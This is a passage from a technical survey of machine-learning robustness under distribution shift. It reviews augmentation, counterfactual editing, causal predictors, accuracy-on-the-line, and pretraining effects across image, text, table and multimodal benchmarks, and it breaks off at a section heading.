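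In text, a developer can replace words with synonyms, delete or swap words at random, or use another model to paraphrase the sentence. A good paraphrase preserves the sentiment of a review, but it would make the data useless for identifying the author.

Mixup blends the pixels of two images, but words can't be meaningfully averaged. A language model first turns each word into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, so a developer can blend the embeddings of two sentences instead. Developers can also search for the small changes to the embeddings that most increase the model's loss. Either method can produce embeddings that don't match any sentence a person would write, so nobody can read the result to check that the label still fits.

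Tables are harder to augment because each column has its own scale and meaning. Adding two years to a person's age hardly matters at 40, but at 64 it makes most Americans eligible for Medicare, the public insurance for older people, which may change the right answer to "Does this person have health insurance?" Occupation codes have no natural order, so averaging two codes doesn't give a job halfway between them. Kolesnikov (2023) suggests in *Wild-Tab* that the lack of advanced augmentation techniques may be an obstacle to robustness in tables.

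If a model takes several modalities (kinds of input, such as video and sound), a developer can blank out one entirely in some training examples so that the model can't depend on it completely.

### Text: rare groups gain more than new writers

The WILDS results for text fit the pattern seen in images. On CivilComments, whose training data includes the groups at risk, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 14 points higher than ERM's.

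The Amazon reviews task is to predict star ratings from reviewers who are absent from the training data. WILDS scores a model by its accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so the model does better for about nine reviewers in ten. ERM scored 53.8%, Group DRO 53.3%, CORAL 52.9% and IRM 52.4%. Posterior drift, meaning that reviewers give different ratings to similar text, may limit all of these methods.

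*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan et al., 2023) introduced BOSS, a benchmark that covers five language tasks, including sentiment analysis and question answering. For each task, a model is trained on one dataset and tested on three others. Yuan and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with five methods, including one that edits words at random and one that makes worst-case changes to embeddings. Some methods helped in particular cases, but none brought a significant improvement overall.

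### Counterfactual editing

People can edit text more carefully than a program that deletes random words. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid workers to reverse the opinion in film reviews while changing as little else as possible. A worker might change "a gripping horror film" to "a tedious horror film".

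The two-cue example shows why this should help. Suppose the shortcut is the genre, which agrees with the label in 95% of the original reviews. A revision keeps the genre and reverses the label, so the genre agrees with the label in only 5% of the revised reviews. In the combined data the agreement is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.05) = 0.5,$$

and the shortcut is useless. The same happens to any feature that the workers leave alone, whatever its original agreement, and the developer doesn't have to know which features are shortcuts.

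Kaushik and colleagues found that, after training only on original reviews, an LSTM, an older type of language network, scored 79.3% on original reviews but 55.7% on revised ones. BERT, a pretrained network, fell from 87.4% to 82.2%. Training on both kinds of review largely removed the drop. This is good evidence that the models had relied on words unrelated to the opinion. However, the revised test reviews came from the same editing process as the revised training reviews, so the improvement may partly reflect familiarity with the editing style.

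Results on other test data were less encouraging. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that the models generalised no better from counterfactually edited data than from the same amount of unedited data. Joshi and He (2022) suggested a reason. If a review contains two reliable cues and the worker edits only one, the other also agrees with the label only half the time, so the model learns to ignore a core feature.

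All of these experiments fine-tuned models much smaller than the leading language models of 2026, so they are weak evidence about how the larger models would respond to the same edits.

### Tables: boosted trees are hard to beat

For tables, the usual baselines are XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost rather than neural networks. They add up many small decision trees, fitting each one to reduce the errors that remain after the earlier ones. They still minimise the average loss on pooled data, so they are a form of ERM.

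Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no tasks in areas such as medicine and finance. They gave every method 100 tuning trials and selected models by accuracy on the training domains. No method consistently beat boosted trees. On the ten tasks with more than one training domain, methods designed for robustness tended to have a smaller accuracy gap between training and new domains, mainly because they were less accurate on the training domains.

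This comparison partly reflects the type of model, because Gardner and colleagues ran Group DRO and similar objectives on a basic neural network. They got much the same results in preliminary tests that combined such objectives with more advanced networks. They tested only one method that blends training examples, a version of mixup for domains, so the study is better evidence about robust objectives than about augmentation.

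The tree models' drop in accuracy ranged from 1.3 points, for predicting income in a new region, to 34.5 points, for predicting whether pupils at new schools will answer their next question correctly. The median was 5.1 points. Gardner and colleagues included only tasks with a statistically significant drop, so the median for all tables may well be smaller.

Kolesnikov compared ERM with nine other methods on three datasets where the target is a number, using a basic neural network throughout. The table shows mean absolute error, so lower is better.

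| Target | ERM, familiar conditions | ERM, shifted conditions | Best other method, shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship power, simulated (kW) | 875 | 932 | 916 (CORAL) |
| Ship power, real (kW) | 996 | 1,576 | 1,531 (IB-IRM) |
| Air temperature (°C) | 1.35 | 1.74 | 1.73 (Group DRO) |

(IB-IRM is a version of IRM that also limits how much information the features carry.)

The best method differs each time, and its error is at most 3% below ERM's. On the simulated ships, IB-IRM's error was 1,136 kW, 22% above ERM's. On the real ships, ERM's error had a standard error of 133 kW, so the 45 kW improvement over ERM there could easily be due to chance.

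Kolesnikov chose the models on validation data from shifted conditions, which should have favoured the robust methods. But on the simulated ships, the ten methods had almost equal validation errors, between 700 and 716 kW, while their test errors ranged from 916 to 1,136 kW. Having some shifted data was therefore not enough to tell which methods would fail on the test data.

### When the same row needs a different answer

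Two people with the same age, education and job may have very different incomes if one lives in California and the other in Puerto Rico. This is an example of posterior drift, which seems to be more common in tables than in images or text. A photograph usually contains everything a person needs to label it, whereas a census table leaves out much that affects income, such as local prices and the state of the job market.

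Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, measured how much of an accuracy drop comes from such changes. Let $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ be the densities of the inputs in the training domain $P$ and the new domain $Q$. They define a shared distribution $S$, with density

$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both domains. Write $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ for the model's expected loss on input $x$ when the label follows the training domain or the new one. The increase in risk then splits into three parts:

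$$R_Q - R_P = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[r_P]}_{\text{inputs change}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q - r_P]}_{\text{relation changes}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]}_{\text{inputs change}}.$$

The middle part compares the two domains on the same inputs, so only a change in the relation between input and label can affect it. For XGBoost, the results included:

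| Task | Training domain → new domain | Drop in accuracy | Share due to the changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Taxi trips | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income | Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% |

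(Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift themselves to obtain an example where mainly the inputs change.)

In 87% of the 169 pairs of domains where performance dropped by more than 8 points, a change in the relation between inputs and labels accounted for over half of the drop. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined 7,650 pairs and also found that changes in this relation were more prevalent in tables, while changes in the inputs dominated in images.

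By contrast, an exploratory analysis of TableShift by Gardner and colleagues suggested that changes in the inputs mattered more than changes in the relation between inputs and labels. The drop in accuracy also correlated with changes in label frequencies (0.71), but this doesn't show which kind of change mattered more, because either can alter those frequencies. Only 4 of the 15 TableShift tasks have a drop above the 8-point threshold that Liu and colleagues used, so a changed relation may be typical of large drops and less important for small ones.

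If missing information causes the failure, the obvious remedy is to collect it. Suppose that among people with a certain job, 80% of fluent English speakers and 30% of others earn above a threshold, both in California and in Puerto Rico. If 90% of these workers are fluent in California and 20% in Puerto Rico, then 75% earn above the threshold in California and 40% in Puerto Rico. A model trained in California without a language column predicts "above" for all of these workers, which is right for only 40% of them in Puerto Rico. With the column, it predicts "above" only for fluent speakers and is right for 72%. Once the column is included, the relation between inputs and income is the same in both places, and only the share of fluent speakers differs.

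When Liu and colleagues added the census column on English ability to the real data, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.4% to 79.7%, and its gap with California shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. They present this as an illustration rather than a rigorous test, and they had labelled data from Puerto Rico to help diagnose the shift. Even so, the new column supplied information that altering the existing columns could not have provided.

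### Do causal predictors transfer better?

Another way to deal with unstable relations is to predict from only the causes of the label. If education affects income in the same way everywhere, a model that predicts income from education should remain accurate in a new region, while one that relies on something merely correlated with income might not.

There is a theorem behind this idea. Suppose the table contains every direct cause of the label, the mechanism that produces the label stays fixed, and new domains differ only through interventions on the inputs. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains all the distributions that such interventions can produce, the causal model is the solution to

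$$\min_\theta \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big].$$

This guarantees the best worst case over interventions of any size. A different model can still do better if the actual shift is mild.

Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), tested the idea on 16 tasks, most of them from TableShift. They used published research to sort the columns of each table by their causal relation to the outcome. For predicting diabetes, they counted education and former smoking as causes. They labeled obesity "arguably causal" because diabetes and its treatment can also affect weight. They considered high blood pressure more likely to be an effect.

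In all 16 tasks, models that used every column were, within the margin of error, at least as accurate as models that used only the causal columns, on both familiar and new domains. The causal models' accuracy also fell at least as much between domains, except in one task where they simply predicted the more common label. In the five tasks where some columns could be identified as effects of the label, adding those columns to the causal ones improved accuracy on new domains.

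The causal models had very little information to predict from. In the two tasks on intensive care, only 5 of 7,491 columns counted as causal, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the majority label. Models trained on a less strict selection, which included the arguably causal columns, did better but never beat models trained on the full table. Nastl and Hardt could apply IRM and four other causally motivated training methods to eight tasks, and none of these methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal columns.

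Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many of the columns classed as causal didn't have a stable relation to the label. In the income data, for example, the relation of income to race and place of birth changed a lot between regions, while many non-causal columns had a nearly constant relation to the label. They suggest that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some columns or lacked data on other causes that differ between regions.

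They add a simulation in which a causal predictor wins. The label is

$$y = ax + s\,b\cdot r + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ is the causal feature, $r$ is a list of other features, and $s$ is 1 in training. When $s$ stays at 1 in the test data, the model with all features does better, and when $s$ is −1, the model with only $x$ does better.

A short calculation shows how large the shift has to be. Assume that all features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the noise has variance 1, and training data are unlimited. The expected squared errors are then $1 + (1-s)^2\lVert b\rVert^2$ with all features and $1 + s^2\lVert b\rVert^2$ with only $x$. The smaller model is better only if $s < 1/2$, so the other features must lose more than half of their effect before it pays to leave them out. (In this equation $r$ also helps to produce $y$, so the simulation is really about stable and unstable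 features, whatever their causal role.)

Nastl and Hardt accept the theorem but argue that real tables rarely meet its assumptions. Machlanski and colleagues' objection is an example of how those assumptions fail, so the two sides disagree less than it might seem. Nastl and Hardt's results also give little support for selecting columns by measured stability instead of causal role. They tested 500 random subsets of columns per task, and only a few, all in the task on pupils' answers, significantly beat the full table. Those subsets all left out the skill being tested, which is almost certainly a cause of whether a pupil answers correctly.

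### Are the gains on multimodal data really marginal?

Dong and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on six multimodal datasets and called most gains over ERM marginal. Two of the datasets are for recognizing actions: EPIC-Kitchens, with videos from three kitchens, and HAC, with actions by humans, animals and cartoon characters. Another contains vibration and sound from motors at different speeds. The other three contain video, sound and text from people expressing opinions, and each dataset is treated as one domain for sentiment analysis.

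In the table below, the "ceiling" is the accuracy of a model trained on data from the target domain. The last column gives the share of the gap between ERM's accuracy and the ceiling that the best method closes.

| Task | ERM | Best method | Lead | Ceiling | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens, video and sound | 59.78 | 64.87 (MBCD) | 5.09 | 71.05 | 45% |
| HAC, video and sound | 68.93 | 70.95 (MOOSA) | 2.02 | 92.81 | 8% |
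| Motor faults | 69.90 | 78.23 (MOOSA) | 8.33 | 99.87 | 28% |
| Sentiment | 65.63 | 66.60 (MOOSA) | 0.97 | 75.22 | 10% |

The lead in sentiment analysis can fairly be called "marginal", and arguably so can the one on HAC, where ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.59 points across three seeds. The lead on motor faults is more than marginal, since the leading method misclassifies 22% of cases instead of 30%.

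Picking the best of eight methods for each task exaggerates the gain a developer could expect. But three methods, MOOSA, CMRF and JAT, each beat ERM in all ten comparisons that used several training domains (four combinations of inputs on each action dataset, plus motor faults and sentiment). MOOSA, which trains the network on extra puzzles such as predicting one modality from another, led ERM by an average of 3.5 points.

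The evidence that gains over ERM are "marginal" is stronger when the network changes. Dong and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with transformers for video and sound. MOOSA then scored 1.1 points below ERM on EPIC-Kitchens and 0.9 below on HAC, and the best of the four methods they retested beat ERM by only 0.7 and 1.5 points. Rankings also changed between tasks. MBCD, the best method on EPIC-Kitchens with video and sound, came last on motor faults.

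More varied training data helped ERM more than any change of method did. Going from one training kitchen to two raised its accuracy by 8.5 points, and adding a second training domain on HAC raised it by 7.4. On motor faults, going from one training speed to three raised it by 27.3 points, so Dong and colleagues' advice to collect "one additional" domain understates the effort in that case. Extra domains may also bring more training examples, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

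### What happens when a modality fails?

Removing the video at test time lowered ERM's accuracy on HAC from 68.9% to 28.5%. Dong and colleagues then trained ERM with modality dropout, which randomly hides one modality during training. This raised accuracy with sound alone to 32.7% and did not change accuracy with both modalities. The 4.2-point gain is small compared with the 40-point loss, probably because sound carries much less information about the action.

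The effect of adding random noise to the inputs varied widely between tasks. When models trained at one motor speed were tested at another, noise reduced every method's accuracy to between 17% and 28%, and guessing among the six conditions would give about 17%. In sentiment analysis, the same kind of noise lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 points.

The most useful modality also changed with the shift. When models trained on English opinion videos were tested on Chinese ones, removing the text left accuracy unchanged or improved it for all nine methods. ERM's accuracy rose from 62.8% to 65.9%. Text is normally an excellent guide to sentiment, but these models had learned to use it only in English, so a developer who kept the modality that was most predictive in training would have made the wrong choice.

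### Which findings carry over between data types?

ERM is also hard to beat on new domains in text and tables, and the rankings of methods are unstable there too. Multimodal data are a partial exception, since a few methods led consistently until the networks changed. Training for known rare groups also helps on text, both on CivilComments and in SubpopBench's results on MultiNLI.

The evidence for designed augmentation doesn't carry over as well. Counterfactual editing is the closest equivalent in text to pasting birds onto new backgrounds, but its benefits outside the edited test sets are doubtful. Benchmarks for tables include almost no tests of augmentation, and posterior drift limits what it could achieve. Changing the background of a photograph works because the bird is still in the picture. But if a table lacks the variable that explains why incomes differ between places, augmentation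 can't supply it, and a developer has to collect that variable or some data from the new place.

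## Do pretraining and higher accuracy bring robustness?

Special methods for robustness might be unnecessary if improving models in general also makes them robust. A classifier that scores higher on familiar photographs may also score higher on unfamiliar ones, and a network pretrained on millions of varied images may already have learned from images like those in the new domain. Good evidence supports both ideas, but it is weakest for shifts in which a shortcut stops working.

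### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from random forests to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. On many datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a line.

The line is straight only on a rescaled plot. With $\Phi$ again standing for the standard normal distribution function, the relation is

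$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{out}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}) + b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the pair of datasets. The rescaling turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 98% into about 2, so it stretches out the differences between very accurate models.

The fit is often very close. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected test set with the same classes, the line explains 99.7% of the variance. It explains 98.4% on fMoW. On iWildCam, it explains 88% for pretrained models but only 54% for models trained from scratch.

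Changing the hyperparameters, training for longer or adding data from the same distribution improved accuracy under shift, but only by as much as the linear trend predicts from the gain in ordinary accuracy.

Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple case. Inputs with label $y = \pm 1$ are normally distributed around $y\mu$ in $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$, multiplies the standard deviation by $\gamma$ and adds a displacement in a random direction. A linear classifier depends on only one direction, and when $d$ is large, a random displacement is almost perpendicular to that direction, so it hardly affects accuracy. All linear classifiers therefore lie close to a line with slope $a = \alpha/\gamma$ and intercept $b = 0$.

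This argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. This is not the case when a shortcut reverses, because the shift is then in a direction the models rely on.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on the unseen one. When they added independent random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, the line explained only 44% of the variance. With noise that had the same covariance as the images, it explained 93%, as their theory predicts.

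### Effective robustness

If ordinary accuracy predicts so much, a method can look robust only because it makes a model more accurate in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore define a model's effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\big),$$

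where $\beta(x)$ is the out-of-distribution accuracy that the line predicts for a standard model with in-distribution accuracy $x$.

Take two models from their paper, and suppose the line has slope 0.7 and $b = 0$, the values in a simulation by Miller and colleagues. Model A has 80% accuracy in distribution. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.80) = 0.842$, the line predicts an accuracy of $\Phi(0.7 \times 0.842) = 72.2\%$ under shift.

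| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Out-of-distribution accuracy | 75% | 76% |
| Prediction from the line | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Effective robustness | +2.8 points | −5.5 points |

A has positive effective robustness, but B is more accurate on the shifted data. If A were the result of applying a robustness method to B, the method would have lowered out-of-distribution accuracy by 1 point. Taori and colleagues call this change in out-of-distribution accuracy relative robustness, and argue that a useful method should make both measures positive. Conversely, moving a standard model along the line from 80% to 90% in-distribution accuracy would raise its accuracy under shift by 9.3 points but give it no effective robustness.

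Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that most robustness methods gave little or no effective robustness on unmodified photographs from new sources. Success on artificial corruptions such as blur and noise correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set.

Some methods had one kind of robustness but not the other. On neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but ResNet-50s trained this way scored 8.5 points lower on average than the same network without adversarial training.

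Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, but the gains on ImageNet-V2 were at most about 2 points, and one network trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below the line. Gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The best model trained on extra data was 29.1 points above the line there, and DeepAugment combined with AugMix was 11.2 points above it. However, DeepAugment alone did worse than ERM on PACS in Yoo and Yoon's experiments.

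### When more accuracy means less robustness

The two-cue example shows when the line should slope upwards. Suppose a model follows the shortcut in a share $p$ of the cases where the cues disagree and the core cue in the rest. If the shortcut agrees with the label at rate $s$ in the new domain, then

$$\text{acc}_{\text{in}} = 0.85 + 0.10p, \qquad \text{acc}_{\text{out}} = 0.85 + (s - 0.85)p.$$

Each point of accuracy gained in distribution raises accuracy in the new domain by half a point when $s = 0.90$, but lowers it by 3.5 points when $s = 0.50$. The relation becomes negative once the shortcut is less reliable than the core cue.

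In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten pretrained networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in their random seeds, and retrained the last layer of each for 1 to 10 epochs with ten further seeds. Within nearly every group of models from the same network, higher accuracy on familiar hospitals went with lower accuracy on the unseen one.

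The in-distribution accuracies in this experiment covered only a narrow range, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as one another. The wider range that resulted showed more clearly that out-of-distribution accuracy first rose with in-distribution accuracy and then fell, as though the later in-distribution gains came from features specific to the training hospitals.

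Earlier comparisons could easily have missed this negative relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted the models from all ten networks together and kept only those trained for 10 epochs. They also found negative relations in four of five further datasets, including Waterbirds, where the epoch with the best in-distribution accuracy was often a poor choice for out-of-distribution accuracy.

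Errors in the data can also make out-of-distribution accuracy fall as in-distribution accuracy rises. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with nuisance features, which have no real bearing on the label, can be enough to produce this negative correlation. It also proves a lower bound on the out-of-distribution error of a linear classifier under these conditions. Intuitively, a model can fit a mislabelled waterbird only by using some incidental detail, perhaps a particular branch. This does little harm while that detail is rare but causes errors in a domain where it is common.

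### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shortcuts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that a strong positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is better evidence of a problem with the benchmark than of shortcuts rarely doing much damage. If ERM has the highest out-of-distribution accuracy and in-distribution gains carry over, the test probably doesn't include a shift that makes shortcuts harmful, so it can't measure the robustness it is supposed to measure.

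The two-cue example supports part of this argument. With $s = 0.90$, a model that always follows the shortcut scores 90% in the new domain and a model that follows the core cue scores 85%. The line slopes upwards even though the better-scoring model relies entirely on the shortcut and would fail if the shortcut became uninformative.

However, a benchmark isn't wrong just because ERM does well on it. Discarding every dataset with an upward line would leave only those on which ERM is likely to be outperformed. Whether those datasets are more realistic depends on how often shortcuts reverse in actual use, which the shape of the line doesn't show. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* quotes Salaudeen making the narrower claim that ordinary training on very large datasets isn't enough in some critical situations.

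An average can also combine gains on some shifted images with losses on others. Suppose a more accurate model raises accuracy from 70% to 85% on four fifths of the shifted images but lowers it from 60% to 30% on the rest. Overall accuracy on the shifted images still rises from 68% to 74%.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such subsets with a gradient-based method called OODSelect. Across widely used benchmarks, they found semantically coherent groups of test images for which accuracy on the line does not hold. The coherence matters because such a search could find some exceptions by chance in almost any large test set. If the images share a recognisable feature, a developer can collect more of them and check whether the failure recurs.

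### Can a developer predict the drop without labels?

Developers often have unlabelled images from a new domain before they have any labels. Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy in the new domain from these images. Average thresholded confidence (ATC), for example, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of validation images above it matches the model's validation accuracy. If 75% of the new images are above that threshold, ATC predicts 75% accuracy.

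Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the true accuracies, which is 1 if a method puts the models in exactly the right order and −1 if it reverses them. These are the results for three of the four methods that did best overall:

| Test data | ATC | Agreement | COTT |
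|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PACS | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CelebA | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 |
| CheXpert | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

(Agreement uses how often models make the same prediction. COTT compares the labels a model predicts on the new data with the true labels in the validation data.)

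The methods work well on some natural shifts and on artificial corruptions, which researchers have tested them on most often. They do badly on the last three datasets, which contain strong spurious correlations. The agreement method assumes that agreement between models follows the same sort of linear trend as accuracy, so it isn't surprising that it also fails on Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues found no clear linear trend.

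Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the cause. A model that associates blond hair with women may confidently label a blond man as "not blond", and a method based on confidence will then overestimate the model's accuracy.

The test design probably explains some of the failures too. The test data included only the worst group, so every Waterbirds test image shows a waterbird on land. A perfect model would answer "waterbird" every time, and COTT would penalize this because most validation images show landbirds. A model that wrongly answers "landbird" more often would better match the mix of validation labels and get a higher score. This would reverse the ranking even if the models were not overconfident.

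To separate the two explanations, Yu and colleagues tested one PACS class at a time, using five methods that can work with a single class. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79. The same five methods average 0.29 on Waterbirds, 0.28 on CelebA and −0.50 on CheXpert, so having only one class can't explain the whole failure. PACS differs from these datasets in other ways, but a strong shortcut remains the most likely reason.

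### How much does the choice of pretraining matter?

In Wiles and colleagues' controlled experiments, pretraining was the best or joint best choice under two of the three shifts. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, compared seven pretrained networks on five datasets, fine-tuning each with several methods. They report 1,330 models, including the following results for ERM with standard augmentation:

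| Pretraining | Waterbirds | fMoW | Camelyon17 | iWildCam | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1.3 million labelled images | 80.7 | 34.9 | 85.5 | 32.2 | 40.9 |
| ResNet-50, 14 million labelled images | 82.9 | 37.2 | 93.7 | 40.9 | 49.8 |
| Vision transformer, 1.3 million labelled images | 76.3 | 34.5 | 90.1 | 38.9 | 47.7 |
| Vision transformer, 14 million labelled images | 88.5 | 37.9 | 93.9 | 39.0 | 47.4 |
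| Vision transformer, filling in hidden parts of 1.3 million images | 81.7 | 39.1 | 93.7 | 28.4 | 43.6 |

(The Waterbirds and fMoW scores are worst-group accuracies, the iWildCam scores are macro F1, and the others are average accuracies on unseen domains.)

Across the seven networks, ERM's score varied by 4.6 points (fMoW) to 12.5 points (iWildCam), depending on the dataset. The training method usually mattered less. Averaged over the networks, CORAL scored within 1.6 points of ERM with standard augmentation on every dataset. But Group DRO scored 5.5 points higher than ERM on Waterbirds and 17 points lower on iWildCam.

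More pretraining data usually helped, but no type of pretraining was best on every dataset. Pretraining models to fill in hidden parts of images gave the best fMoW score and the worst iWildCam score. Liu and colleagues suggest that this method suits satellite images and tissue slides because they have informative detail throughout, whereas recognising an animal depends more on features learned from object labels.

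With the best network and augmentation for each dataset, ERM matched or beat the best published single-model result on all five. The margin ranged from zero on DomainNet to 4.7 points on fMoW. But Liu and colleagues count as ERM a form of mixup that weights the loss by group size, and on Waterbirds they also sampled all groups equally. The Waterbirds score of 92.6% therefore depended on group labels, and Group DRO reached the same score with the same network. Liu and colleagues also chose the best combinations from many after seeing the results, whereas most of the published methods started from weaker weights. These choices weaken the study's evidence that ERM alone is enough, though its evidence that pretraining matters is still strong.

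Jeon and colleagues also found that the starting weights matter. Pretraining raised a vision transformer's average accuracy from 49.6% to 78.5% on the controlled datasets and from 50.6% to 70.9% on the real ones. The 70.9% was the highest average of any method they tried on real data, although the transformer used no special method for robustness.

However, pretraining doesn't always lift a model above the line. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or fMoW became more accurate but stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On iWildCam, the pretrained networks followed a different line. This may be because ImageNet shows animals and objects from many viewpoints, which helps with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, since these are all taken from above.

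### Is the test domain already in the pretraining data?

CLIP appeared to break this pattern in 2021. It can classify images without training on the task (zero-shot classification) by comparing each image with a written description of every class. Radford and colleagues, who introduced CLIP, reported that their best zero-shot model matched a standard ResNet-101 on ImageNet, at 76.2% accuracy. On sketches of the same classes, it scored 60.2%, compared with 25.2% for the ResNet.

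In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (2022), Fang and colleagues separately tested possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the size of its training set, the variety of that data, the use of language in training and at test time, and the training objective. Variety in the training data explained most of the robustness, and the other factors contributed little or nothing. This agrees with Taori and colleagues' finding that more varied data was the only widely effective intervention.

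But varied data collected from the web probably include sketches. If a model has trained on many sketches, classifying more of them isn't domain generalisation, even if the fine-tuning data contain only photographs. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* points out that the usual definition of the task doesn't cover pretrained weights, so a test domain can count as "unseen" when it is absent from the fine-tuning data but present in the pretraining data.

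For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues divided images from LAION, a very large web dataset, into natural photographs and renditions such as drawings, then trained new CLIP models on the separate collections. Models trained without renditions did much worse on renditions, so a large part of CLIP's apparent generalisation came from having trained on the same styles. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) cites this result as evidence that robustness needs structural solutions rather than just more data. That claim goes further than the experiment supports, because the experiment also shows that adding data from the right domain works.

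In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), Teterwak and colleagues divided the test images in existing benchmarks by how well a pretrained model already matched each image to the text of its correct label. Recent domain generalisation methods did well on the closely matched images, but every method tested struggled on the rest. Similarity to the pretraining images predicted performance less well than this match did, so it isn't enough for the pretraining data to contain similar images if the model hasn't learned them well. The division is a little circular, because images that one model matches poorly are likely to be hard for other reasons too. Still, it shows that a high average on these benchmarks may come mainly from images the pretrained model already matched well.

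This contamination isn't a problem for a developer who wants to classify sketches, because CLIP's training on sketches helps with that task. But its benchmark scores give little reason to expect good results on a new type of medical scan that hardly appears on the web.

### Zero-shot models on specialised data

A zero-shot model never trains on the developer's dataset, so it can't learn the shortcuts in it. Jeon and colleagues tested seven such models, released between 2021 and 2024. On the controlled datasets they averaged 82.3%, about the same as a pretrained and fine-tuned ResNet-50. They had their clearest advantage under spurious correlation, where most of the fine-tuned methods scored lower. On the real datasets, however, they averaged only 32.2%:

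| Model | Controlled datasets | iWildCam | fMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-large (2021) | 86.2 | 13.7 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | 88.2 | 4.6 | 16.3 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 82.6 | 51.8 | 25.6 | 58.1 |
| Pretrained ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 82.6 | 66.8 | 49.8 | 86.8 |

On Camelyon17, guessing would score 50%, so these models could barely detect tumours. They might do just as badly on slides from any hospital, perhaps because they have learned too little about tissue slides. Their low scores therefore don't show that they are sensitive to a change of hospital.

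The scores also depend on the wording of the prompt. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on dSprites was 49.0% with a general prompt to classify the image and 86.4% with a prompt to classify the object in it. Jeon and colleagues report results for the prompt with the highest test score on each dataset, so even the low averages are somewhat optimistic estimates of the accuracy a developer would get with a fixed prompt.

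GPT-4o's large lead over the older models on iWildCam suggests that such results go out of date quickly. The leading models of 2026 may score much higher.

### How fine-tuning can lose robustness

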